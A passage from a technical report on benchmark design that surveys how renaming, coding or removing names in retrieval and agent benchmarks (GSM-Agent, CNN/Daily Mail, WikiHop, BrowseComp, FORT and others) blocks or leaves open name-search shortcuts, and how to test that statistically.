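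The leak in SWE-bench was also more serious than a name in a GSM-Agent identifier would be. The future commits contained the solution, while a file called "kellys_apple_price_label" would lead the agent to only one of the facts, and it would still have to do the calculation. But in both cases, whether the information is hidden depends on all the tools the agent has, because a name that GSM-Agent's search tool can't reach may be easy to find with a shell command.

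### Showing, hiding or searching the metadata

A benchmark maker who moves names into metadata can choose among three arrangements:

| Metadata | Can the name find a document? | Can it confirm whose document it is? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable | Yes | Yes | Name search works again |
| Shown after retrieval | No | Yes | Another tool may make the name searchable |
| Hidden throughout | No | No | The question may be unanswerable |

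Searchable metadata makes name search more effective than it was before the rewriting, because a list of the people involved includes Natalia even when the original text left her name out, as in her diary entry about May. This works for testing whether an agent can look up someone's records, but it defeats the purpose of anonymising the text.

Showing the metadata after retrieval, as GSM-Agent does, usually works best when the question names the protagonist. The agent has to find each rewritten document by its content, but it doesn't have to guess whose document it has found.

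Hiding the metadata throughout prevents an agent from using it as a shortcut, but this works only if the texts alone identify the right documents. Their content can be unique, for example if nobody else in the collection sells clips, or the documents can form a chain. An order slip with Kelly's name might contain an order number that also appears on an unnamed price label, so an agent could connect the label to her.

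If another document fits the question equally well, no amount of reasoning can choose between them. *Example: two chats in the collection read "I sold 48 clips this month" and "I sold 30 clips this month", and only the first is Natalia's. She sold half as many in May, so the total could be 72 or 45.*

The solvability filter would not detect this, so a benchmark maker would have to search the whole collection for documents that support a different answer.

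Questions about two people can be unanswerable even when the model receives the right documents. In one example, Kelly and Becky bought apples, one for $10 and the other for $9. One had a $1 discount and the other a $3 discount, but the four documents don't show who is who. If the $1 discount applied to the $10 purchase, they paid $9 and $6, a difference of $3. If it applied to the $9 purchase, they paid $8 and $7, a difference of $1. The question implies that Kelly paid more, but that doesn't show which discount applied to which purchase. A model that guessed would still pass the filter about half the time.

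Giving each woman her own substitute name, used in both the question and all her documents, would identify her without metadata, but an agent could search for the substitute as easily as for the original name.

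## Replacement names, codes and questions that name nobody

Some benchmarks replace names with other names or codes. Consistent renaming means using the same substitute in the question and in every document. It stops a model from using what it remembers about the real person, but it doesn't stop name search, because the question and the documents still share a name.

*Example: a tester renames Marie Curie.*

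- Original question: "Where was Marie Curie born?"
- Original document: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."
- Renamed question: "Where was Ines Falk born?"
- Renamed document: "Ines Falk was born in Warsaw."

Replacing "Marie Curie" with "Ines Falk" in both the question and the document forces a model to use the document instead of its memory. But searching for the new name finds the document as easily as searching for the old one did. Either search would also find all the evidence if it were spread over four documents.

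Renaming can even make name search easier. If several problems each had a different Alice and the benchmark maker gave each Alice her own code, a lexical search for one code would return only that Alice's documents.

Renaming also does little to hide an exercise that a model has memorised. If Natalia became Farida, the model could still recognise the problem from the 48 clips and "half as many in May".

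### Codes in news stories

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues made early use of codes in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). They turned about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles into roughly a million questions. Both websites summarised their articles in bullet points, so the researchers made each question by removing one name or other entity from a bullet point. A model had to fill the gap using the article.

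"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" (Hermann et al., 2015) replaced names with codes to stop models from answering questions about a news article without reading it. Given the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", a model trained on the Daily Mail would guess "cancer", because so many of the newspaper's headlines are about beating it. The software grouped all the expressions that referred to the same person or thing and replaced each group with a code. It shuffled the codes every time it loaded an example, so a model couldn't learn to associate a code with a particular person or thing.

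One of their examples is about Jeremy Clarkson, a television presenter accused of hitting a producer. The anonymised question is "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says." Remembering the incident no longer helps a model answer. But Clarkson is also ent212 in the article, so a search for that code finds a sentence that nearly repeats the question and another that contains the answer, ent193.

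Hermann and colleagues concluded that the task truly measured reading comprehension. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, were less convinced after sorting 100 of the CNN questions by hand:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| The words around the gap also appear around the answer in the article | 13 |
| One sentence in the article says the same thing in other words | 41 |
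| A partial clue, such as a shared word or concept, points to the answer | 19 |
| The answer requires several sentences | 2 |
| The software made a serious mistake in assigning codes | 8 |
| The question is ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 |

The codes stopped models from answering from memory, but most questions could still be answered by matching the question with a sentence or a few words in the text. A fairly simple classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN questions, more than any of the neural networks that Hermann and colleagues had tested. It relied most on matching the words next to the gap. Without that feature, its score on a development set fell from 67.1% to 60.5%.

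The feature closest to name search checked whether a possible answer appeared in the same sentence as an entity or verb from the question. Removing it lowered the score only to 66.0%. This suggests that the classifier didn't depend much on shared codes, although its other features may have captured some of the same information.

### Masked answers in WikiHop

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) applied a similar idea to questions about several documents. One question in its dataset, WikiHop, is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The article about the gardens mentions Mumbai but not the country, and the article about Mumbai says that the city is in India. For each question, a model receives an average of about 14 documents and 20 possible answers.

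In a masked version, the researchers replaced each possible answer with one of 100 codes, as in "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7." A code stands for the same answer throughout one question but usually for a different one in the next. Only possible answers get codes, so the gardens' name generally stays in both the question and the documents. A search for that name can still miss the article about Mumbai because the question takes two steps, not because of the masking.

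The table shows how masking affected accuracy. The first three methods do not read the documents for meaning, while FastQA and BiDAF are neural reading models of the time.

| Method | Original names | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| Choose the most common answer to that type of question | 38.8% | 12.0% |
| Choose the answer that most often accompanies one of the documents | 36.7% | 7.4% |
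| FastQA | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| BiDAF | 42.9% | 54.5% |

Masking reduced the accuracy of both guessing strategies to chance or below. But it also made the task easier for the reading models, probably because they could pick out a one-word code more easily than the exact words of a longer name. In MedHop, a companion dataset about drugs, the names were already one-word identifiers. Masking them lowered BiDAF's accuracy from 47.8% to 33.7%, which supports this explanation.

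Codes can also become a surface cue. When Welbl and colleagues gave BiDAF only the MedHop documents that led to the answer, it scored 99.3% with masking, apparently because it had learned to recognise codes. In a searchable collection, a benchmark maker would need to put codes in the distractors too, or an agent could find the evidence by searching for "MASK".

Codes also have the side effect of making names easier to follow through a text. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) notes that every masked mention is unambiguous, whereas a real person might appear under a surname, a title or a nickname.

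### New names in novels and other long prompts

Long-context benchmarks later used renaming for the same purpose. The three below put the whole text in the prompt, and their published results predate most current models.

For the 2024 benchmark *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues had people choose keywords and phrases to replace in the text, question and answer. In one example, David Beckham replaces Albert Einstein. The question asks for the scientist widely acclaimed as the foundational figure of modern physics, and the correct answer is now David Beckham, so a model that answers "Einstein" from memory gets it wrong. The question names nobody, but it closely matches a sentence in the text about the founders of modern physics, so a model can still find the passage by its wording.

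To make such matching less reliable, Yuan and colleagues added similar but irrelevant facts to some texts. GPT-4 wrote the facts, and people corrected any that contradicted the original text. One describes Albert Beverley, a pioneer of modern astronomy, and another describes John Einstein, a founder of modern mathematics. A search for part of the name or description could also return these added facts.

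They tested 12 models on texts of up to 256,000 words. They report that confusing facts could lower scores substantially and that their methods reduced the bias from memorised knowledge. Neither result shows how much models relied on searching for names.

*∞BENCH* (InfiniteBench; Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed the names of main characters and other important entities in novels, and in the matching questions and answers. One question has the form "How much money in total did A spend on lunch?", which is much like a GSM-Agent question about Alice. A search for the new name would work as well as one for the old name, but it would probably not be very precise, because a main character appears throughout a novel.

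The best of the four models tested scored only 22.2% on the open-ended English questions. Further analyses covered text length, evidence position and prompting, but not renaming, so they don't show how much the new names contributed to the difficulty.

In another ∞BENCH task, Zhang and colleagues removed some mentions of characters' names from film and drama scripts, without substituting anything, and asked models who the missing characters were. GPT-4 identified 8.5% and Claude 2 identified 46.5%. Both are old models, but the scores suggest that working out whom an unnamed passage is about can be difficult in itself.

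*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the culprit in a mystery story. The stories are in the public domain, and many are famous enough for a model to remember the culprit. The paper compares the original text with versions in which the characters swap names or receive the names of Harry Potter characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars.

In the results section, GPT-4o and two related models did best on the original stories. Their accuracy fell noticeably when the characters swapped names, then rose again with the famous names. The abstract, however, says that widely recognised names were especially harmful. If the results section is right, one explanation is that a model that remembers the culprit's name still finds it in the swapped version, where it belongs to someone innocent. With Harry Potter names, the remembered name is gone, so the model has less reason to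 choose the wrong character.

A drop after a swap may therefore partly measure how well a model resists a misleading memory. It is weak evidence about name search, because the question contains no character's name.

### Different names in different documents

To block name search, a substitute has to change from one document to another.

*Example: a question asks how many clips K7 sold altogether. One document says that K7 sold half as many clips in May as in April, and another says that V31 sold 48 clips in April.*

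A search for "K7" finds the May document but not the April one. An agent that finds the April document by searching for clips still cannot link K7 to V31, so the collection must either state that they are the same person or contain enough clues to work it out.

If a third document says that K7 and V31 are the same seller, a search for "K7" finds both that document and the one about May, and the agent can then search for "V31". As in MuSiQue, the agent has to discover a name before it can take the next step. But both steps are still name searches, and the agent never has to think about which month is missing. If a register listed four aliases for one person, with one document under each, an agent could collect all the evidence with four searches.

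A link that has to be inferred requires more thought. K7's diary might say that she runs the only stall outside the school, and V31's sales record might mention that stall. The benchmark maker then has to check that no other seller in the collection could fit the description.

In some CNN questions, an entity has a different code from the one it has in the article, because the software failed to recognise that the two were the same. In one, a rapper cancels a show for an organisation that is entity280 in the question and entity249 in the article. Chen and colleagues treated the eight questions with such errors as unanswerable, although their two systems still got three and four of them right.

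*LONGHARNESS BENCH* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses roles to link documents. In one task, a model receives 700 memos and must find the 15 that conflict with the others. For example, one memo says Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, and another gives her a slot on Monday at 9 a.m. A third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. instead. A search for "Lee" would find the first two memos but miss the third, which contains the mistake.

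Each mistake replaces the correct person or thing with another of the same type. Pham and colleagues sometimes choose a replacement that is correct elsewhere in the memos, so that its name alone doesn't reveal the mistake. They say this prevents "an entity-name shortcut", by which they mean spotting a wrong answer by its name rather than using a name to gather evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of cases when it read everything directly. With a harness that searched by meaning, it succeeded in 6%, because memos with similar meanings did not necessarily complete the chain of evidence. With mini-swe-agent, a harness that can run code, it succeeded every time by putting the facts in a table and checking them with a script. Aliases with clear links may therefore offer little protection against an agent that can read the whole collection and write a program to join the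 links.

### Questions that describe their target

A question that identifies its target by description rather than by name gives an agent no name to search for.

BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark for agents that search the web, has 1,266 questions of this kind. *LakeQA* (2026) explains that the question writers started with a known fact and added conditions until it was the only possible answer. They had to check that up to five simple searches did not reveal it and that leading models of the time could not answer the question. The writers added more conditions if another person could find the answer within ten minutes.

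BrowseComp-Plus uses some of the same questions with a fixed collection of documents. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) gives an example of a question about a literary work from before 2023. The question gives the place the protagonist comes from and the fact that one of the author's parents was the first professor of a certain field in their country, but names neither the work nor the author.

Questions that name nobody are hard for lexical search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that, with the whole question entered as one query, BM25 found 4.7% of the evidence documents in its first 100 results, while the dense retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B found 47.7%. BM25 had beaten the dense retriever DPR in the earlier tests by Sciavolino and colleagues, where the questions contained a name.

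The length of the documents, as well as the missing names, contributed to BM25's poor results. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document raised an agent's recall with BM25 by 64% in relative terms. An improvement of that size would still leave BM25 far behind in the single-query test.

Agents can do much better than a single query because they can follow one clue at a time. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a BrowseComp score of 91.2% for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Agents can now answer most of these questions, which the best models could not answer when people wrote them.

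Researchers also produce questions like these automatically to train search agents. *WebSailor* (2025) describes obscuring information so that an agent has to compare and combine facts and can't simply look up the answer. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) has three levels:

- **Light:** a close description or synonym replaces a main name, so "Beijing" becomes "the capital of China".
- **Moderate:** roles and vague places or periods replace one or two important names, dates or locations.
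- **High:** nested descriptions replace every identifying name in the question.

Lightly obscuring a name does little to block name search, because almost any model can turn "the capital of China" back into "Beijing" and search for that. If the agent can work out one name and use it to find the rest, harder descriptions only delay name search.

Vaguer descriptions can also fit more than one answer. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) obscures medical questions, then checks that each still has a unique answer and contains no obvious names. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) recommends deleting conditions that reveal too much, because a question without names can still be easy.

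### When one clue is enough

Deng and colleagues studied why long questions with many clues can still be easy. Their main idea is that an agent doesn't need every clue, only a set that fits nobody but the right answer. They call this an identifying set. For a solver that uses no prior knowledge and answers only after finding evidence, the number of searches must be at least:

min over all identifying sets P of max(M(P), D(P))

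M(P) is the smallest number of searches that could retrieve evidence for every clue in P. D(P) is the length of the shortest possible chain of searches in which each search depends on something the previous one found.

*Example: a question gives four clues about a person. Each is on a different page, and an agent needs a name from each page to find the next. If all four clues are necessary, M and D are both 4, so the agent needs at least four searches. But if the first clue fits only one person, that clue is an identifying set by itself. M and D are then both 1, and one search can be enough.*

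The same reasoning applies to name search. If the question and every needed document contain the protagonist's name, no search depends on the result of another, so D is 1. If one search returns all those documents, M is also 1.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples of agents' searches, the question gives four clues to a year, including a United Nations convention and a fight between two martial artists. The agent searched only for another of the clues, the first regular colour broadcasts on an American television network, and the results pointed to 1951, the correct answer.

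A distinctive phrase can work just as well as a name in a search. Another question describes a union leader at length without naming him, but quotes him as saying that people "want to work, not protest". The agent used that phrase in a search, and the results named Jack Munro.

They also describe questions where one page supports several clues, and others that the model can answer without searching. When a question led from a Roman conqueror through a naval battle to a legendary queen, the model proposed Cleopatra before running any search.

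To measure how common such shortcuts are, Deng and colleagues gave agents 200 questions from each of several training sets. The table shows Qwen3.5-397B's results on four sets, including the team's own, FORT. The last three columns cover only the questions it answered correctly. A round can include more than one search.

| Question set | Accuracy | Round in which the answer first appeared | Searches per question | Model named the answer before finding it |
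|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 49.5% | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% |
| OpenSeeker | 67.5% | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| REDSearcher | 59.5% | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 60.5% | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% |

DeepResearch-9K obscures names at three levels, yet when the agent succeeded, the answer appeared after only 3.4 rounds on average. The agent may have spent many of its later searches checking an answer it had already seen. This shows that removing names doesn't guarantee a long search for evidence, though it doesn't prove that the agent recognised the answer when it first appeared.

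FORT combines several defences. It uses little-known subjects, takes facts from different sources and gives priority to clues that could apply to many people or things. It also hides the names that connect one fact to another and replaces exact values with broader descriptions, so "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A search agent then attempts each question, and FORT revises those that are too easy or impossible.

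When Deng and colleagues removed these defences one after another, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and the average number of searches fell from 92.3 to 30.7. Together, the defences therefore made the questions harder. The comparison with other question sets is more prone to bias, because the researchers had used similar measurements to revise FORT's questions.

The defences also made some questions ambiguous. A manual check found that only 72% of the drafts the agent first failed to solve had a unique answer. Revisions such as changing "a certain European capital" to "the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe" raised this to 90%. Of 50 questions accepted without revision, three also lacked a unique answer.

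### Finding five people out of 160

Another task by Pham and colleagues makes any one clue less useful by asking for several people at once. The model receives a query and about 120,000 tokens of documents describing 160 people. The query sets three to five conditions, which may concern a person's habits, present situation or ties to others. The model must identify only the five people who meet all the conditions.

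For each condition in the query, two to four more people fail that condition but meet all the rest. Their documents contain misleading evidence. If the query asks for people who regularly use public transport and eat fruit, Maya might qualify because she has both habits. Leo does not, because he has only planned a bus trip and bought a watermelon-scented candle.

The query contains none of the five names, so an agent can't start by searching for them. The documents do contain names, so once the agent has found a candidate, it can search for that person's name to gather the rest of the evidence. This is a sensible use of name search because the agent must first work out whom to look for.

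The order of the searches also affects how many checks an agent needs. At least one condition applies to no more than 16 people and another to at least 96, but the agent can't tell from the query which these are. With four conditions, checking everyone against every condition takes 640 checks. An agent that first finds the 16 or fewer people who meet the rarest condition needs at most 48 more checks after that. The rarest condition isn't enough to identify the five, though. With four conditions, at least six of the near-misses also meet it, so at least 11 people do.

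The table shows how often each model found exactly the right five people. In direct reading, the model has all the documents in its prompt. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent let the model work with files and run commands, RLM divides the text among further model calls, and the ReAct harness searches by meaning.

| Model | Direct reading | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | RLM | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
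| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 56% | 42% | 44% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 48% | 66% | 34% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 46% | 52% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 0% | 4% | 20% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

No approach was best for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with direct reading, while GLM-5.3 failed every time with direct reading but got the table's highest score with mini-swe-agent. Searching by meaning was not the best approach for any model. One reason may be that the near-misses are written to resemble the correct evidence. For example, a mention of a watermelon-scented candle resembles evidence of a fondness for fruit.

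A model that finds four of the five people gets no credit. Agents could also fail by using up their budget of three million tokens. Pham and colleagues didn't test a version with the names in the query, so their scores don't show how much easier name search would have made the task.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Shortcut blocked | Shortcut left open | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent renaming | Remembering facts about the person | Searching for the new name | Famous substitutes bring their own associations, and a memorised problem may still be recognisable |
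| Swapping characters' names | Remembering who did what | Searching for a name in the question | Memory may point to the wrong character |
| Codes that change between questions | Remembering facts and guessing common answers | Searching for the code, or matching other words | Codes may be easier to pick out than names, and mistakes in assigning them can make questions unanswerable |
| Adding similar but irrelevant facts | Matching part of a name or description | Searching for the full name | People have to check for contradictions |
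| Different aliases in different documents | Gathering all the evidence with one name | Following the aliases one by one | Without a clear link, the question may be unanswerable |
| Describing the target without naming it | Searching for a name copied from the question | A distinctive clue or phrase, or prior knowledge | More than one answer may fit |
| Several conditions with many near-misses | Starting from a name or relying on one clue | Checking every person against every condition | Tests are expensive, and one mistake can cost the whole answer |

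## Testing whether the shortcut has been blocked

Zhu and colleagues compared GSM-Agent scores across three embedding models and three collection sizes, but the October 2025 version of their paper reports no comparison with and without anonymisation. All the published scores come from collections in which some documents were anonymised, so they can't show whether anonymising them made agents think harder about what was missing, made the documents harder to understand, or changed very little.

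A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the shortcut has been blocked. It would require a copy of the collection from before the rewriting, a program that searches only for names, and a few models to run on both the original and the rewritten versions.

### A program that searches only for names

The program searches for each name in the question and keeps the documents whose metadata match. The tester runs it on both copies of the collection and compares its recall.

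*Example: a problem has four documents that all contain the protagonist's name, and a search for the name finds every document that contains it. Recall is 100%. If each document then has a 30% chance of losing the name, average recall falls to 70%, and the program finds all four documents for only 24% of such problems.*

The share of problems for which the search returns all the evidence matters more than average recall, because an agent usually needs every relevant document. Real figures could be higher or lower than these, because documents about namesakes can crowd out the evidence even before anonymisation, and a dense search can still find some documents after the name has been removed.

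The program should have the same limits on searching as the agents. Running it with grep as well would show how well the rewriting blocks the shortcut in a harness that offers grep.

A model can then do the arithmetic with whatever the program finds. This gives the shortcut its own accuracy score, which readers can compare with the agents' scores. If the program scored 45% and an agent scored 50%, the agent's score would be poor evidence that it had reasoned about missing facts.

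### The blocking effect

A fall in the program's recall does not show that real agents were searching by name. To find out, the tester runs the same agents on the same problems with both copies of the collection. An agent that relied on names should do worse with the rewritten copy.

Accuracy can also fall because the rewriting damaged the text, as when "April" becomes "last spring". The tester therefore repeats the comparison in the oracle setting, where a name can't help the model find anything. The blocking effect is the difference between the two drops:

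Blocking effect = drop in accuracy with search − drop in accuracy in the oracle setting

*Example with invented figures:*

| Setting | Original documents | Rewritten documents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Oracle | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The blocking effect is 20 − 5 = 15 points, an estimate of how much accuracy the agent lost because the documents became harder to find.

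The result means more alongside the name-only program:

| Recall of the name-only program | Blocking effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barely falls | Near zero | The shortcut is still open |
| Falls sharply | Near zero | The rewriting closed the shortcut, but the agent had not depended on it |
| Falls sharply | Large | The agent had depended on names, or the search tool can't find the rewritten documents by their content |

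To decide between the two explanations in the last row, the tester can write a good query for each missing fact, such as "clips sold in April", and run it on both copies. If these queries find the rewritten documents about as often as the originals, the agent probably failed to write such queries. If they mostly miss the rewritten documents, the search tool is at fault.

### What the subtraction assumes

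The formula assumes that damage to the text lowers scores by the same number of percentage points in both settings. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because a damaged document can't mislead an agent that never finds it.

Another option is to assume that the damage lowers oracle accuracy and search accuracy by the same proportion. In the example, oracle accuracy fell to 90/95 of its original value. The same proportional loss would take search accuracy from 70% to 66.3%, so the blocking effect would be the remaining drop to 50%, or 16.3 points.

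The choice between subtraction and the proportional method matters more for weak agents. Suppose an agent's accuracy with search fell from 20% to 15%, while its oracle accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Subtraction gives a blocking effect of zero, but the proportional method gives about 4 points. A tester should publish all four accuracies so that readers can use either method.

The formula also assumes that documents became harder to find only because they lost the name. But a model that rewrites a document may also shorten it, change its style or drop a useful word such as "receipt".

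*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can connect two facts about a person or company whose name has been replaced with "the subject". As a control, Maharjan and Liu restored the names. Without the names, accuracy on questions about little-known actors was 20.63 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 16.73 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester could likewise restore the protagonist's name in GSM-Agent's rewritten documents and change nothing else. Any change in how often agents found the documents would then come from the name.

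In the oracle setting, the model also doesn't have to check whose documents it has. An agent that searches may find the right document and reject it because it can't tell that "the customer" is Kelly. This loss would count towards the blocking effect even though the agent had found the evidence. If the search-complete rate shows that agents find all the evidence as often as before, but they give fewer correct answers, they are probably failing to recognise or understand the evidence.

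GSM-Agent's solvability filter ran after the rewriting, so it probably removed many of the problems that the rewriting had damaged. An oracle comparison on the remaining problems would therefore make the rewriting look safer than it was. To judge the rewriting method, a tester should choose the problems before applying the filter.

### How many problems the test needs

GSM-Agent's scores come from samples of 100 problems, and another 100 would give somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

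Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of problems. For an accuracy of 67%, roughly GPT-5's score, and 100 problems, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 6.6 points. By the usual 5% standard, two runs must differ by about 13 points (1.96 × 6.6) before a tester can rule out chance.

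The blocking effect is even less certain because it combines four scores. If those scores in the invented example came from independent samples of 100 problems, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 30 points. With 7,323 problems for each score, the margin would be less than 2 points.

Even these margins may be too narrow for small samples. The position paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual methods tend to greatly underestimate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answered all 100 oracle problems correctly, the formula would give a standard error of zero, although the model might well fail the next problem.

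#### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Running each agent several times would reduce only one of the two kinds of noise described in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Repeated runs average out prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise remains, because the benchmark still contains one set of questions and not another. Running GPT-5 on the same 100 problems with more random seeds would therefore not show how it would do on a different 100.

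A tester should not count ten runs on 100 problems as 1,000 problems. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors that group repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent.

A paired comparison helps more. The tester compares each problem with its own rewritten version, so differences in difficulty between problems largely cancel out.

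*Example: an agent solves 70 of 100 problems with the original documents and 50 with the rewritten ones. It gets 25 problems wrong that it had got right, and 5 right that it had got wrong. If the tester treats the two runs as independent, the margin of error on the 20-point drop is about 13 points. In a paired comparison, the standard error is √((0.30 − 0.20²) ÷ 100), or 5.1 points, and the margin is 10 points.*

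Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest difference that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Independent comparison, one run | 11 points |
| Independent comparison, average of many runs | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, average of many runs | 2 to 4 points |

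Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually greater than data noise in paired comparisons. Wang's figures are for two models answering the same questions, whereas an anonymisation test gives one model two versions of each question's documents. The same reasoning applies, but averaging may help less if anonymisation affects some questions much more than others.

#### Using the runs that already exist

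Zhu and colleagues could get a partial answer without building a new collection. They could compare problems that happened to keep all their names with problems that have the same number of documents but lost at least one name. In a sample of 100, only about 25 problems would have kept all their names, and the margin of error would be around 21 points. With agents' results on all 7,323 problems, the margin would be about 2.5 points. The solvability filter could still bias the comparison slightly.

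#### Checking the test itself

A tester also needs to know that the experiment can detect a real effect and does not produce false ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both checks as part of a design for a different purpose. In a null test, the researchers compare two samples from the same model, which should differ only by noise. In a positive control, they introduce a change known to have an effect and confirm that the test detects it.

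For GSM-Agent, the null test could be two runs of one agent on the original collection. A positive control could delete one needed document from every problem, which should cause a large drop in score. The same design also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. This matters if blocking the shortcut appears to have almost no effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

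### Side effects of removing names

Removing names can change a model's score even on tasks that don't require search. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven standard benchmarks. They replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, using the same place label for every "London" in a text.

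Without the names, scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, but by 22 to 47 points on RGB, which gives models documents to answer from. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five models did at least as well without the names.

The RGB result is a warning for GSM-Agent, where models also answer from documents, but it may not apply directly. The anonymising software had a recall of just over 91%, so it could have missed a name in a question but replaced it in the documents, so that the two no longer matched. Deußer and colleagues also left out mathematics because it rarely involves personal information, and the strongest models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, are old.

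A smaller test with GPT-4o mini compared ways of hiding names. Substitutes that kept people and places distinct worked much better than a single marker such as "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no noticeable difference. Like a single marker, GSM-Agent's roles, such as "the customer", can blur distinctions between people. The metadata should help a model tell them apart, and an oracle test would show whether it does.

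#### Renaming the characters in a television drama

Even consistent renaming, which keeps everyone distinct, can lower scores. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, that tests whether models can recognise hostile remarks made in polite language. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days, and everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited her.

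Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names and aliases in two different ways for 508 of the questions, but kept the dialogue and the relationships. The table shows the average accuracy across the two versions.

| Model | Original names | New names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.17% | −9.74 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22% | 32.48% | −3.74 points |
| Qwen3-8B after training on other scenes | 63.39% | 64.07% | +0.68 points |

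The plot was unchanged, so the drop for Qwen3.8-Max probably came from losing what it associated with the original names. The drop for Qwen3-8B is less certain. If the runs had been independent, ruling out chance would have required a difference of about 6 points, although a paired analysis could detect a smaller one. The trained model kept its accuracy, so renaming does not necessarily make these questions harder.

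This effect should be smaller in GSM-Agent, where the protagonists are invented shoppers rather than characters from a famous drama. But a model may remember some of the original exercises, and a familiar name could help it recall one. An oracle test would capture the loss of that cue as well as any damage to the text.

#### When removing names helps

Anonymisation can also make models rely more on the text they are given. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, gave models a conversation and a related fact and asked for the next reply. They then replaced names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models could not draw on what they had memorised about real people and films. All six models in the main comparison kept closer to the supplied facts, scoring 0.33 to 5.04 points higher on a 100-point measure. Their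 replies usually sounded slightly less natural.

If names in GSM-Agent's documents were similarly distracting, oracle accuracy could rise after the rewriting. The formula still works in this case. *Example with invented figures: accuracy with search falls by 10 points, while oracle accuracy rises by 2. The oracle drop is −2, so the blocking effect is 10 − (−2) = 12 points.*

### When a drop comes from noise or ambiguity

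A drop in scores on rewritten problems is easy to misread, as research on another descendant of GSM8K shows. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used 100 GSM8K problems and 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. The paper concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning, and it became well known as evidence for that claim.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of these models again, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others and for the 50 versions of each problem being related. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

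The original analysis tested whether each model's scores on the new versions differed from its score on the 100 GSM8K problems, but it treated that original score as exact, ignoring its data noise. A tester would make the same mistake by treating an agent's accuracy on 100 unrewritten problems as its true accuracy.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, contrary to what the original paper said. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The rewriting had made the arithmetic harder as well as changing the wording. Similarly, rewriting a GSM-Agent document may remove a date as well as a name.

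The remaining drops had different causes. Phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it did the arithmetic itself but not when it wrote a program to do it. Gemma-2b's drop was no longer significant when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities before the solution. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old, so the results are a better guide to testing methods than to current models' abilities.

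Not every drop is noise, since *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that all 14 model configurations it covers did significantly worse on versions of GSM8K problems with deeper changes to their meaning. Changing only names and numbers is a milder change, so the two findings are compatible.

#### Irrelevant facts that were not irrelevant

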